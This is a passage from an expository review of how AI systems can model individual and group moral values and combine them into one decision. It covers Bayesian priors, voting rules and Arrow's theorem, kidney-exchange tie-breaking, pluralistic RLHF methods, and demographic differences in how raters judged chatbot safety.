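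The assumption that people's weights follow a bell curve has also drawn criticism. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) simulated populations of Moral Machine players whose weights had the same averages and covariances but different skews. They gave the Bayesian model the true group values and covariance matrix, but a neural network still predicted better when the weights were not normally distributed. The network made the same prediction for everyone who faced the same crash, and training it further on a person's own eight answers did not help significantly. The result is a reason to try other shapes for the prior, but not a better way to learn what one person values.

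### Choosing the group and the spread

Kim and colleagues say a group can be a country, a culture or a region with shared customs, and leave the choice open. A designer can also decline to use groups. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on adapting language models to individual users, starts every simulated user from the same prior, which gives every consideration equal expected weight and has a single number that controls the spread. This avoids ethnic labels but makes learning slower at first wherever most people agree that one consideration matters more than another.

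*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and modeled each ethnic group's values separately. In the experiment, 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States played a cooking game in which they could give onions to a disadvantaged player, which lowered their own score. In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The researchers then learned each group's values through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions. The program trained on Latino players' games learned to share more than the one trained on White players' games.

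The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, far larger than the gap of 0.10, and the difference between the groups accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. That difference was statistically significant only in the first of three one-minute rounds. In the third round, people whom a computer-controlled player had helped in the second shared significantly more than they had at first. A program that used these group values would need an individual layer like Kim's to detect that a particular Latino player never shares.

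If a survey exists, the model can use it to estimate how much values vary within a group. Otherwise someone has to guess the spread, and guesses tend to be too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues used a language model to estimate people's likely trade-offs, with a plausible range for each. In their tests on Swiss travelers, they had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before the program learned from choices as fast as it did with a simple fixed spread. With a prior as narrow as the original, a person would have to contradict the stereotype many times before the program changed its estimate noticeably.

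Some chatbots behave as if the group's norm were nearly fixed. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave language models social situations in which a local custom conflicted with a person's stated preference. Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people preferred otherwise, while Llama often allowed the preference. Naming a different country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. Following the custom can be the right choice, because a guest may care more about her host's customs than about her own comfort. But in a parallel study of people in five countries, participants agreed least when they judged situations in their own culture, so even the custom can be an unreliable starting point.

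### People with several memberships

The woman from São Paulo who lives in Boston belongs to several groups, and Kim's model allows her only one. A simple extension adds up separate effects:

her prior mean = general mean + effect of Brazilian birth + effect of Japanese descent + effect of living in Boston.

In Arcanjo and colleagues' population model, each personal characteristic has the same effect on values whatever the person's other characteristics, so Japanese descent would have to shift people's values equally in São Paulo and Tokyo.

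A mixture prior keeps the groups separate and gives each a probability. Suppose the woman has an even chance of resembling either group in the table above. Before she answers anything, the program expects a weight of 0, halfway between the two means. Her few answers then point to 1.5, which is about 4.5 times as likely for a member of the first group as for a member of the second. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first group to 82 percent, and the estimate becomes

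0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0 ≈ 0.61.

With nine times the data, the probability rises to 99 percent and the estimate to nearly 1.25. A wrong starting probability does less damage than a wrong label, because her answers correct both the weight and the group membership.

Strictly, though, a mixture describes someone who belongs to exactly one unknown group, and the woman belongs to several. The 82 percent reflects how closely her answers resemble those of one group. A program that stored it as a fact about her ethnicity would be classifying people by their opinions.

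### Groups learned from the answers

If membership only stands for similar answers, a program can do without ethnic groups and look for clusters in the answers themselves. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes one version, in which each user belongs to one of K unnamed types:

P(next answer) = sum over types of P(next answer | type) × P(type | earlier answers).

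This is the mixture from the last example, except that the types come from the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related method, PAL, which learns subgroups or individual positions in a common space of preferences and can adapt to a new user from a few examples.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, compared learned groups with countries. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed in 11 ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against complexity and is better when lower. A model with four learned groups scored 12,148, a model that gave everyone the same weights scored 12,403, and a model whose weights depended on country and type of AI system scored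 12,660. The differences by country and type of system were still statistically significant in a separate test.

The comparison favors the learned classes because they allow for differences between people in the same country and the country model does not. A fairer comparison would have used normally distributed individual weights, as in Kim's model. Carroll and colleagues tried them, but the result fitted the data worse than the model with common weights. Since common weights are the special case with no spread, this points to a problem in the fitting, and the researchers call the results unreliable.

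Country still helped to predict a person's class. With other factors held equal, their estimates imply these starting probabilities:

| Learned class | Average of the four countries | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 14.9% | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Balanced moderates | 28.3% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47.2% | 63.6% | 35.3% |
| Safety conscious | 9.6% | 2.5% | 16.9% |

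A system could use the column for a user's country as its prior, then let her answers outweigh it. Age, gender, attitude to AI and knowledge of AI did not significantly predict which class a person belonged to.

The researchers chose the class names, which need some caution. People in the "ethically disengaged" class had weights near zero for almost every principle, but careless clicking would produce the same pattern. The Chinese participants came from a different recruitment platform than the others, so their larger share in this class may partly reflect how attentively people on that platform answer surveys.

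Clusters may also be a poor way to describe moral differences. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people predicted how others would divide money. A model in which people place others on continuous scales matched these predictions better than over 15,000 models in which people sort others into types. The study tested how people picture one another, so it is only indirect evidence of how their values are distributed.

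The case for separate types is strongest where opinion is split. If half of a population gives a consideration a weight of 2 and the other half gives it −2, the average of 0 describes nobody. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, makes this argument for humanitarian aid, where a rule averaged over many cultures could be one that no culture holds. The AllotNet model has eight sets of weights over seven criteria and mixes them in proportions that depend on facts about the participant. Nowak tested it on 5.6 million simulated sessions whose hidden structure he had fixed in advance. It recovered the hidden segments with an agreement of 0.671, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model has not yet been trained on real participants' answers. Once it has, Nowak plans to compare it with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which is of the same family as Kim's and needs less data.

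### Several priors at once

All these methods end with one prior, even if it is a mixture. Imprecise probability instead keeps a set of priors and updates each one separately. With the two groups in the example, the woman's few answers give a range of 0 to 0.75 for her weight, and nine times as many answers narrow it to between 1.0 and 1.25. Suppose a program should favor the young on her behalf only if her weight exceeds 0.5. With few answers, the two priors lead to different decisions, so the method doesn't settle what the program should do. With more answers, both priors lead the program to favor the young, and the choice of group no longer affects the decision.

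With a mixture, the system would have started with 0.61 and acted on it, although that figure depends on an assumption of even odds. The set shows that the decision still depends on the label, which makes it attractive when the label is ethnic. The drawback is that a set can leave the decision open. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that a set of probabilities generally gives only a partial order, so some options can't be ranked against each other. A chatbot can then ask another question, but a car about to crash needs a further rule. The designer must also decide which priors to include, since a set containing every conceivable prior may never settle anything.

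Agreement can also mislead when each person holds a set of priors. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that people with conflicting tastes can favor the same option solely because each relies on a different prior. The paper calls this spurious unanimity and proposes rules that do not have to follow it.

### Credences over moral theories

The priors so far describe how much weight people give to features such as youth. A program can instead spread its confidence over whole moral theories. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, set this out formally. Each theory t gives every action a a number t(a), called its choiceworthiness. Each theory also has a credence c(t) between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. The best-known way to combine them is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

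score(a) = c(t₁) × t₁(a) + c(t₂) × t₂(a) + …

In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a store of insulin or one unconscious patient. Suppose saving the insulin scores 10 and saving the patient scores 1 under utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being. Under a theory of duty that requires rescuers to help whoever is in immediate danger, the scores are 0 and 5. With a credence of one half in each theory, the weighted average is 5 for the insulin and 3 for the patient.

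The sum makes sense only if the theories' numbers are on a common scale, and comparing them raises the same difficulty as comparing Ana's preferences with Ben's. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) distinguishes between theories whose numbers are comparable, theories whose numbers are not, and theories that only rank actions. Even on a common scale, a theory with little credence can determine the sign of the total if its numbers are extreme, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, if a theory with a credence of 5 percent gives an action −1,000 and all the others give it 40, the total is −50 + 38 = −12.

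*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trains agents with fixed credences, but Szabo and Modgil want credences to change with the situation. The robot has little time to work out how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian score for the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil would lower the credence in utilitarianism for that action alone. If that credence falls to a tenth of its former value and the credences for the action are rescaled to sum to 1, the insulin's score drops from 5 to 0.9 and the robot saves the patient.

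Using separate credences for each action can make a program choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory gives actions A and B scores of 10 and 9, and another gives them 2 and 1. Both rank A higher, but if the credences are 0.1 and 0.9 for A and 0.5 each for B, A scores 2.8 and B scores 5, so the program picks B. Szabo and Modgil accept this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. It looks more like a reason to put the doubt in the scores instead of the credences. If the robot cannot tell how many lives the insulin will save, it can lower the utilitarian score itself, and then it will never choose an action that both theories rank lower.

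Szabo and Modgil treat a credence as the share of people who endorse a theory, which a survey can measure and correct, separately for each country if needed. In philosophy, a credence is usually someone's confidence that the theory is true. If support for utilitarianism in a country rises from 40 to 60 percent, a credence in Szabo and Modgil's sense has to rise with it, but a person's confidence in the theory should rise only if an opinion's growing popularity is evidence that it is true.

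## Combining different people's values into one decision

Kim and colleagues' Bayesian model can estimate what a Danish passenger and a Japanese passenger each value, but a car carrying both can take only one action, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their values. The rule might count every person equally, count every group equally, protect whichever group fares worst, or follow one person picked at random. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), such rules express different moral priorities, so predicting people's answers well may not be a good enough reason to choose one in high-stakes settings.

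### Majority, average and worst-off group

Suppose a hundred people share a car and must agree on one of two settings. Seventy prefer setting 1 by 1 unit each, and thirty prefer setting 2 by 3 units each.

Suppose seventy out of a hundred people prefer option 1 by 1 unit each, and the other thirty prefer option 2 by 3 units each. Option 1 wins a majority vote. An average also takes the strength of preferences into account. Counting preferences for option 1 as positive, the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so option 2 wins. Option 2 also wins under a rule that minimizes the worst-hit group's loss, because each of the thirty would lose 3 units under option 1, while each of the seventy would lose only 1 under option 2.

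If we halve the minority's units to 1.5, each of the thirty still makes the same choices, but the average becomes 0.7 − 0.45 = +0.25, and option 1 wins.

| Rule | Minority's preference counts as 3 units | Minority's preference counts as 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Option 1 (70 to 30) | Option 1 (70 to 30) |
| Average | Option 2 (−0.2) | Option 1 (+0.25) |
| Smallest worst loss | Option 2 (a loss of 1, not 3) | Option 2 (a loss of 1, not 1.5) |

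As with Ana's and Ben's numbers, nobody can check whether 3 or 1.5 is correct. The worst-loss rule makes the same choice with either number, but it would switch to option 1 if the minority's preference counted as less than 1 unit. Majority vote doesn't take strength of preference into account, so it would pick option 1 even if the seventy hardly cared and the thirty stood to lose their lives.

Rawls's idea of helping whoever is worst off depends on how well off people are, not on what they lose. Suppose the seventy would be at 5 under option 1 and 4 under option 2, while the thirty would be at 10 under option 1 and 13 under option 2. The seventy are worse off than the thirty under both options, so this rule picks option 1, where the seventy do better.

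### A voting system for driverless cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a complete system of this kind from the Moral Machine's data, using 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors. The program fits a separate set of 23 weights to each visitor's answers. As in Kim's model, utility is a weighted sum of features, but the random noise in people's choices follows a bell curve, so the probability that a visitor chooses outcome x over outcome z is

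P(x over z) = Φ(weighted sum for x − weighted sum for z),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 1 gives 84 percent.

A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million people's models, so the researchers combine them in advance into a single model by taking the plain average of their weights. When a dilemma arises, the car applies a voting rule to the preferences this model predicts.

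Different voting rules often produce different winners. Plurality counts first choices, a Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the Copeland rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in their system, because the option with the highest average utility is a winner under all three. Their proof requires a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and that never makes an option lose because some voters moved it up. It also requires preferences that follow the bell-curve model above or the similar Plackett-Luce model. In both models, if one option has a higher average utility than another, any ranking that places it above the other is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

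This guarantee applies only to the averaged model, not to the people whose models were averaged. For the seventy and the thirty, the average gap is −0.2, so the averaged model predicts that option 2 would get 58 percent of votes. But the individual models predict that option 1 would get 59 percent, since each of the seventy votes for it with a probability of 84 percent and the thirty almost never do. The averaging decides the result before any voting rule is applied, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

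Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten. The individual models are probably a bigger source of error. In simulations with 30 comparisons per voter, the system found the right winner 84 percent of the time, but real visitors to the Moral Machine had made only about 14 comparisons each. A food charity in Pittsburgh later tried the same approach with a few dozen donors, volunteers and staff. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90 percent of their choices.

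### How often a minority gets its way

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended these guarantees to a setting where one option counts as better than another if a majority prefers it, but left open whether voters could manipulate the result. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined that question for averaged weights in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They imagined a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group agreeing with one another.

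Each group's weights form an arrow whose direction represents its priorities, and the average is an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority's share of the disputes it wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30 percent whose arrow is as long as the majority's, this share falls as the groups disagree more. The minority wins 26 percent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but only 12.5 percent when they are 150 degrees apart and the groups disagree about five dilemmas in six.

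That calculation assumes everyone reports their preferences honestly. If the minority wants cars to protect passengers and the majority leans slightly towards pedestrians, the majority can exaggerate its preference to pull the average back to what it actually wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that a majority can always do this. The two groups may never settle on a stable pair of reports, particularly if they are similar in size and almost completely opposed, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie because no car used their answers, but they would have a reason if a carmaker announced that its cars would use them.

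Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reward for lying in this setting, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the weights of one person picked at random also makes honesty the best strategy, and the minority wins exactly 30 percent of disputes. Economists have known this method since the 1970s and have generally disliked it because it leaves too much to chance.

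### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Because nobody can check the units, a designer might prefer to collect only rankings. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a price. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks x above y, the group does too.
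- The group's order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y, and not on where they put other options.
- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting gives no consistent ranking if three groups of equal size rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates the condition about other options. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x-u-v-y-w and the other half y-w-x-u-v. The Borda count picks x. If u and v drop out, it picks y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The driverless-car system avoids this problem because the averaged model never produces such a mixture of rankings, whatever the real voters think.

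The theorem does not apply to the seventy and the thirty, who have only two options. With two options, majority voting meets all three conditions. The theorem also does not rule out averaging utilities, which uses information that rankings leave out, but anyone who averages them has to trust the units again. It also allows rules that work only for some populations. Suppose people disagree about how much risk a car should shift from pedestrians to its passengers, and everyone likes a setting less the further it is from their own favorite. Majority voting then ranks the settings consistently. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, cites Arrow for the view that no single rule can fully represent plural values, a broader claim than he proved.

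### Group sizes and group boundaries

If a rule counts groups instead of people, its result depends on where officials draw the boundaries. In the version of the example where the minority's preference counts as 1.5 units, counting every person equally gives +0.25, so option 1 wins. Counting the two groups equally gives (1 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.25, so option 2 wins. An official might then split the seventy into two categories of 35, similar to how the American government put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories in 1997. The average over three groups is (1 + 1 − 1.5) / 3 = +0.17, so option 1 wins again even though no one has changed their opinion.

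Category boundaries can also change the result of the worst-loss rule, which picked option 2 when the minority's preference counted as 3 units. Suppose ten of the seventy would lose 4 units each under option 2 and the other sixty only half a unit, so that the average loss is still 1. If those ten get a separate category, the worst loss under option 2 rises to 4, and the rule picks option 1. Finer categories give small groups with strong preferences more power under this rule, and if every person is a category, the person who reports the largest loss decides the outcome.

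Counting people equally avoids these problems, but then the result depends on who takes part. If a survey of a hundred people includes 24 members of the minority instead of 30, the average rises from the original −0.2 to +0.04, and option 1 wins.

### Tie-breaking weights in kidney exchange

Kidney exchange is a useful test case because researchers limited which decisions they based on their numbers. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that should affect priority and four that should not. Respondents named age 80 times as an acceptable ground and 10 times as an unacceptable one. They named health behavior, such as diet and drug use, 53 and 5 times, general health 44 and 9 times, and having dependents 18 and 5 times.

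Freedman and colleagues considered only attributes that more people had accepted than rejected, which excluded race. They then kept the three most popular and dropped dependents, criminal record, expected future, contribution to society and attitude. Most people who thought of dependents were in favor of using them, so they were dropped mainly because few people thought of them. Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example.

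Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to a similar omission in the Moral Machine. In their view, leaving race out of a system hides a bias many people have, while people's other preferences are still included without scrutiny. The first kidney survey partly addresses this objection, but its respondents came from the same online marketplace as the people who later compared the patients.

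In the second survey, 289 people compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major illness. The researchers gave each type of patient a score p such that

P(people choose patient i over patient j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so about 81 percent of people would choose the healthy one. Freedman's and Noothigattu's teams both point out that this does not make the healthy patient four times as worth saving. People can agree almost unanimously about a small difference. People in the survey also never had to weigh two patients against three, which is why Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties.

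In 20 simulations of five years each, the original algorithm and the one with tie-breaking scores both matched about 62 percent of the patient-donor pairs. The original algorithm gave every type of patient roughly that chance of a match. The algorithm with scores matched young, healthy, light drinkers almost twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with skin cancer in remission.

### Language models and the same patients

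In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave these comparisons to nine language models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

The models' choices matched people's for the two most and the two least favored types of patient, but often differed for the rest. People generally put age before drinking, though they tended to prefer a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A weighted sum can produce such a strict priority if one weight is larger than all the others combined.

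The models were also much more consistent than people. In a set of 14 comparisons from another survey, people chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while the models did so 0.2 to 6.2 percent of the time. Dickerson and colleagues worry that this consistency hides reasonable disagreement. But a majority vote would also give the same answer every time, and patients may reasonably want a hospital to treat identical cases alike. A model that chose the less popular patient as often as people did would in effect follow a randomly chosen person each time, with the drawbacks that economists see in that method.

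The coin toss is stronger evidence that people and models differ. When the researchers added "flip a coin" as a third answer, people chose it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less than people did. In *Who gets the kidney?*, an article from the university, Fetzer (2026) reports Hosseini's suggestion that people may want to avoid responsibility for the choice. If so, people who choose the coin toss do not always think both patients have an equal claim, and it is less clear that a model should copy them.

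Training on human answers only partly helped. The team trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on the same people's later decisions. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When a coin toss was allowed, the trained models used it, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had chosen a patient. The human answers came mostly from Western, educated and rich populations, so the study cannot show whether the models fit some cultures' values better than others'.

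### Training language models for more than one group

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that get a high score from the reward model.

If the raters disagree, this process amounts to a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. A Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. If developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, they get the Copeland rule instead. Borda counts are sensitive to extra options, so adding several paraphrases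 of one answer to the training data can change the other answers' scores.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how accurately a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. This fell to 49 percent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 percent, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. They also proved that a group must lose something compared with having a model trained for it alone, and that this minimum loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

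MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group. It does not need ethnic labels, because it assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in small steps, at each step improving its answers for the group that currently has the lowest score.

For one pair of groups, GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbot better than the original in 57.5 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60 percent by the minority's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority scored 55 percent by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. The test used only 50 prompts, so the 15-point gain for the minority is more convincing than the 2.5-point gain for the majority.

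The groups in these tests may also have been easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, most raters wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones, and a model trained with MaxMin-RLHF learned to write reviews that were both positive and short. The seventy and the thirty have no such compromise. To find the worst-off group, the method also has to compare scores between groups. A reward model is trained only on the differences between the scores of answers, so adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would leave every prediction unchanged, but the program might then never treat that group as the worst off.

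Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for minorities that make up less than about 20 percent of raters, because it learns each group's reward model from that group's few ratings. Their version assumes that all groups judge answers by the same underlying traits but weight them differently. Everyone's ratings then help to identify the traits, much as in partial pooling. This improved the win rate by up to 20 percent.

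A common alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, described in *MPO* (2025), adds up several rewards using weights that somebody has to set in advance. The method in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each answer against the rewards of its own preference group, so that a large group's ratings do not outweigh a small one's. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) limits how much the reward model's performance may differ between demographic groups. Developers who use it need to know which group each rating belongs to, so they have to decide on a list of categories. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in controlled data that averaging systematically disadvantages minorities, and suggests that developers check for this before releasing a system.

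Developers can also keep more than one ranking. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to replace a population's rankings with a small set that represents them in proportion, so that several reward models could vote on each answer. One of its three standards of proportionality can be guaranteed only for certain kinds of preferences, such as those that fall along a single line. Developers would also still need a rule for counting the votes.

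## Chatbot safety ratings by race, country and individual record

Building a separate reward model for each ethnic group is worthwhile only if the groups judge chatbots differently. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for such differences among 252 paid raters in the United States and India. The raters judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. Between 60 and 104 raters checked the last reply in each conversation for problems such as bias and misinformation. If a rater found even one problem, the researchers counted that rating as "unsafe".

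In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 U.S. raters who judged this reply, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to mentions of lynching.

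Race helps predict how raters judged this conversation. In two equal-sized groups with these rates, guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right 53 percent of the time, and guessing by race would be right 67 percent of the time. F_ST, the share of disagreement that lies between groups, is about 12 percent, ten times the average for ethnic groups in Desmet and colleagues' surveys. But with so few raters, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers also picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it is probably not typical.

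### Race in combination with gender, education and severity

To find patterns across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models, which are related to Kim's model of Moral Machine players. The models assume that each rater feels some amount of concern about each reply:

concern = rater's own leaning + level for the conversation + effects of race, gender, age and education + effects of combinations + noise.

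In the models, a rater answers "safe" if their concern is below one threshold, "unsafe" if it is above a second, and "unsure" if it falls between them. Partial pooling makes the estimates more stable where there are few ratings. The models also adjust for the round of data collection, because the conversations in the third and final round were more harmful on average.

The model includes combinations of characteristics because two together can have an effect that neither has alone. If a White man has a 50 percent chance of calling a first-round reply unsafe, the model's central estimates are 60 percent for an otherwise similar White woman and 45 percent for an otherwise similar East Asian man. If the effects of race and gender simply added up, an East Asian woman's chance would be 54 percent, but the model estimates 25 percent for her and 82 percent for a South Asian woman.

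Homan and colleagues report the effect of each combination as a multiplier. A value of 1 means the combination adds nothing to the separate effects, and a higher value means more concern.

| Combination | Estimate | 95% interval | Raters in the ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian and female | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 | 24 |
| South Asian and female | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 | 46 |
| Indigenous, more harmful conversation | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.53 | 10 |
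| Indigenous, high school education or less | 3.12 | 0.79 to 15.71 | 10 |
| South Asian, second round | 1.00 | 0.04 to 24.70 | 46 |

The third and fourth rows come from a version of the model that covers only the 656 conversations that the researchers had graded for harmfulness. In that version, an Indigenous rater's chance of calling a reply unsafe rises from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones. For White raters, the difference between benign and extreme conversations is 11 percentage points.

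Age had a clearer effect than race did by itself, with younger raters calling more replies unsafe on average. This pattern did not hold in every conversation. In the lynching conversation, older raters objected more often, by 67 to 55 percent.

### Ten raters and a wide interval

Homan and colleagues estimate the effect of a lower level of education on Indigenous raters at 3.12, which they call "staggering". The 95 percent interval, which contains the true value with a probability of 95 percent if the model is right, runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Since a value of 1 means no effect, less education might make these raters slightly less concerned, make no difference, or make them very much more concerned. Homan and colleagues put the chance that the effect is positive at 94 percent.

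The interval is wide because the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and only some of them can have had no more than a high school education. Each gave about 400 ratings on average, which is enough to learn a good deal about those ten people but not much about Indigenous people in general. The model estimates that raters' leanings vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the scale of concern, so the average of ten randomly chosen people could differ from their group's true average by 0.5. An error of that size would change a 50 percent chance of an "unsafe" rating to 31 or 69 percent.

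The category is also very broad, combining American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues grouped them to protect the raters' privacy, and they acknowledge that this hides large differences in language and culture. The "Other" category has seven people: four of Middle Eastern or North African origin, two who preferred not to state their race, and one who chose "Other". Another 44 raters have no recorded race or ethnicity.

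In the last row of the table, the estimate is almost exactly 1 and the interval runs from 0.04 to 24.70. Multiracial raters in the second round have nearly the same estimate and interval. Both probably reflect the model's prior, because the study had few or no ratings that could have changed it. A Bayesian model produces an estimate for every combination in its formula, even those about which the data provide no information. A program that copied the estimates without their intervals would therefore treat a lack of data as a finding of no difference.

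Later researchers recruited raters more evenly across groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses safety ratings of AI-generated images from nearly equal numbers of raters in each combination of ethnicity, age and gender. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes giving each of 30 such groups its own language model, instructed to rate images from that group's viewpoint, such as that of Asian women of Generation X. Equal numbers make the averages of small groups more precise, but members of the same group can still disagree.

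### Country and ethnicity in the same sample

South Asian raters seem to be more concerned than White raters in the simpler models, which leave out combinations. It is hard to tell whether this is related to being South Asian or to living in India, because none of the models includes country. The first two rounds recruited raters in India and the United States and balanced them by gender and country, while the third recruited only in the United States and balanced them by ethnicity.

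The same problem affects the comparison between rounds. From the first round to the third, South Asian raters' concern rose much more than White raters' did. Homan and colleagues suspected that people of color might be more sensitive to harmful content, and the third round contained more of it. But the South Asian raters in that round all lived in the United States, while many of those in the earlier rounds presumably lived in India, so both the raters and the conversations differed between rounds. When the researchers used each conversation's graded severity instead of its round, only Indigenous raters clearly differed from White raters in their sensitivity to severity.

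The labels a study uses can depend on which ones the dataset provides. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, uses the 990 conversations from the first two rounds and groups their 173 raters by country, age, gender and education, but not by ethnicity. A difference that one study attributes to South Asians could therefore appear in another as a difference between Indians and Americans.

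### Offensive comments in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries, which makes it possible to compare the effects of region, country and personal values. Its 4,309 participants, in 21 countries grouped into eight regions, each rated how offensive 40 social media comments were. Everyone worked in English and had to report a high level of proficiency, so the Egyptian and Vietnamese participants were probably not typical of their countries.

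On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in a region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The differences between regions remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status. They were somewhat smaller among participants who had received a definition of "extremely offensive".

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. Some of the variation between individuals must come from differences in how they use the rating scale.

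Participants also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much a person values care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers tested whether these values explain the regional differences. For example, people in one region might take offense more quickly because they value care more. Care and purity explained a small part of the differences, with average effects of 0.034 points for care and 0.007 for purity, compared with a gap of 0.39 points between the most and least sensitive regions.

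The researchers also split each person's care score in two:

person's score = country's average + person's deviation from that average.

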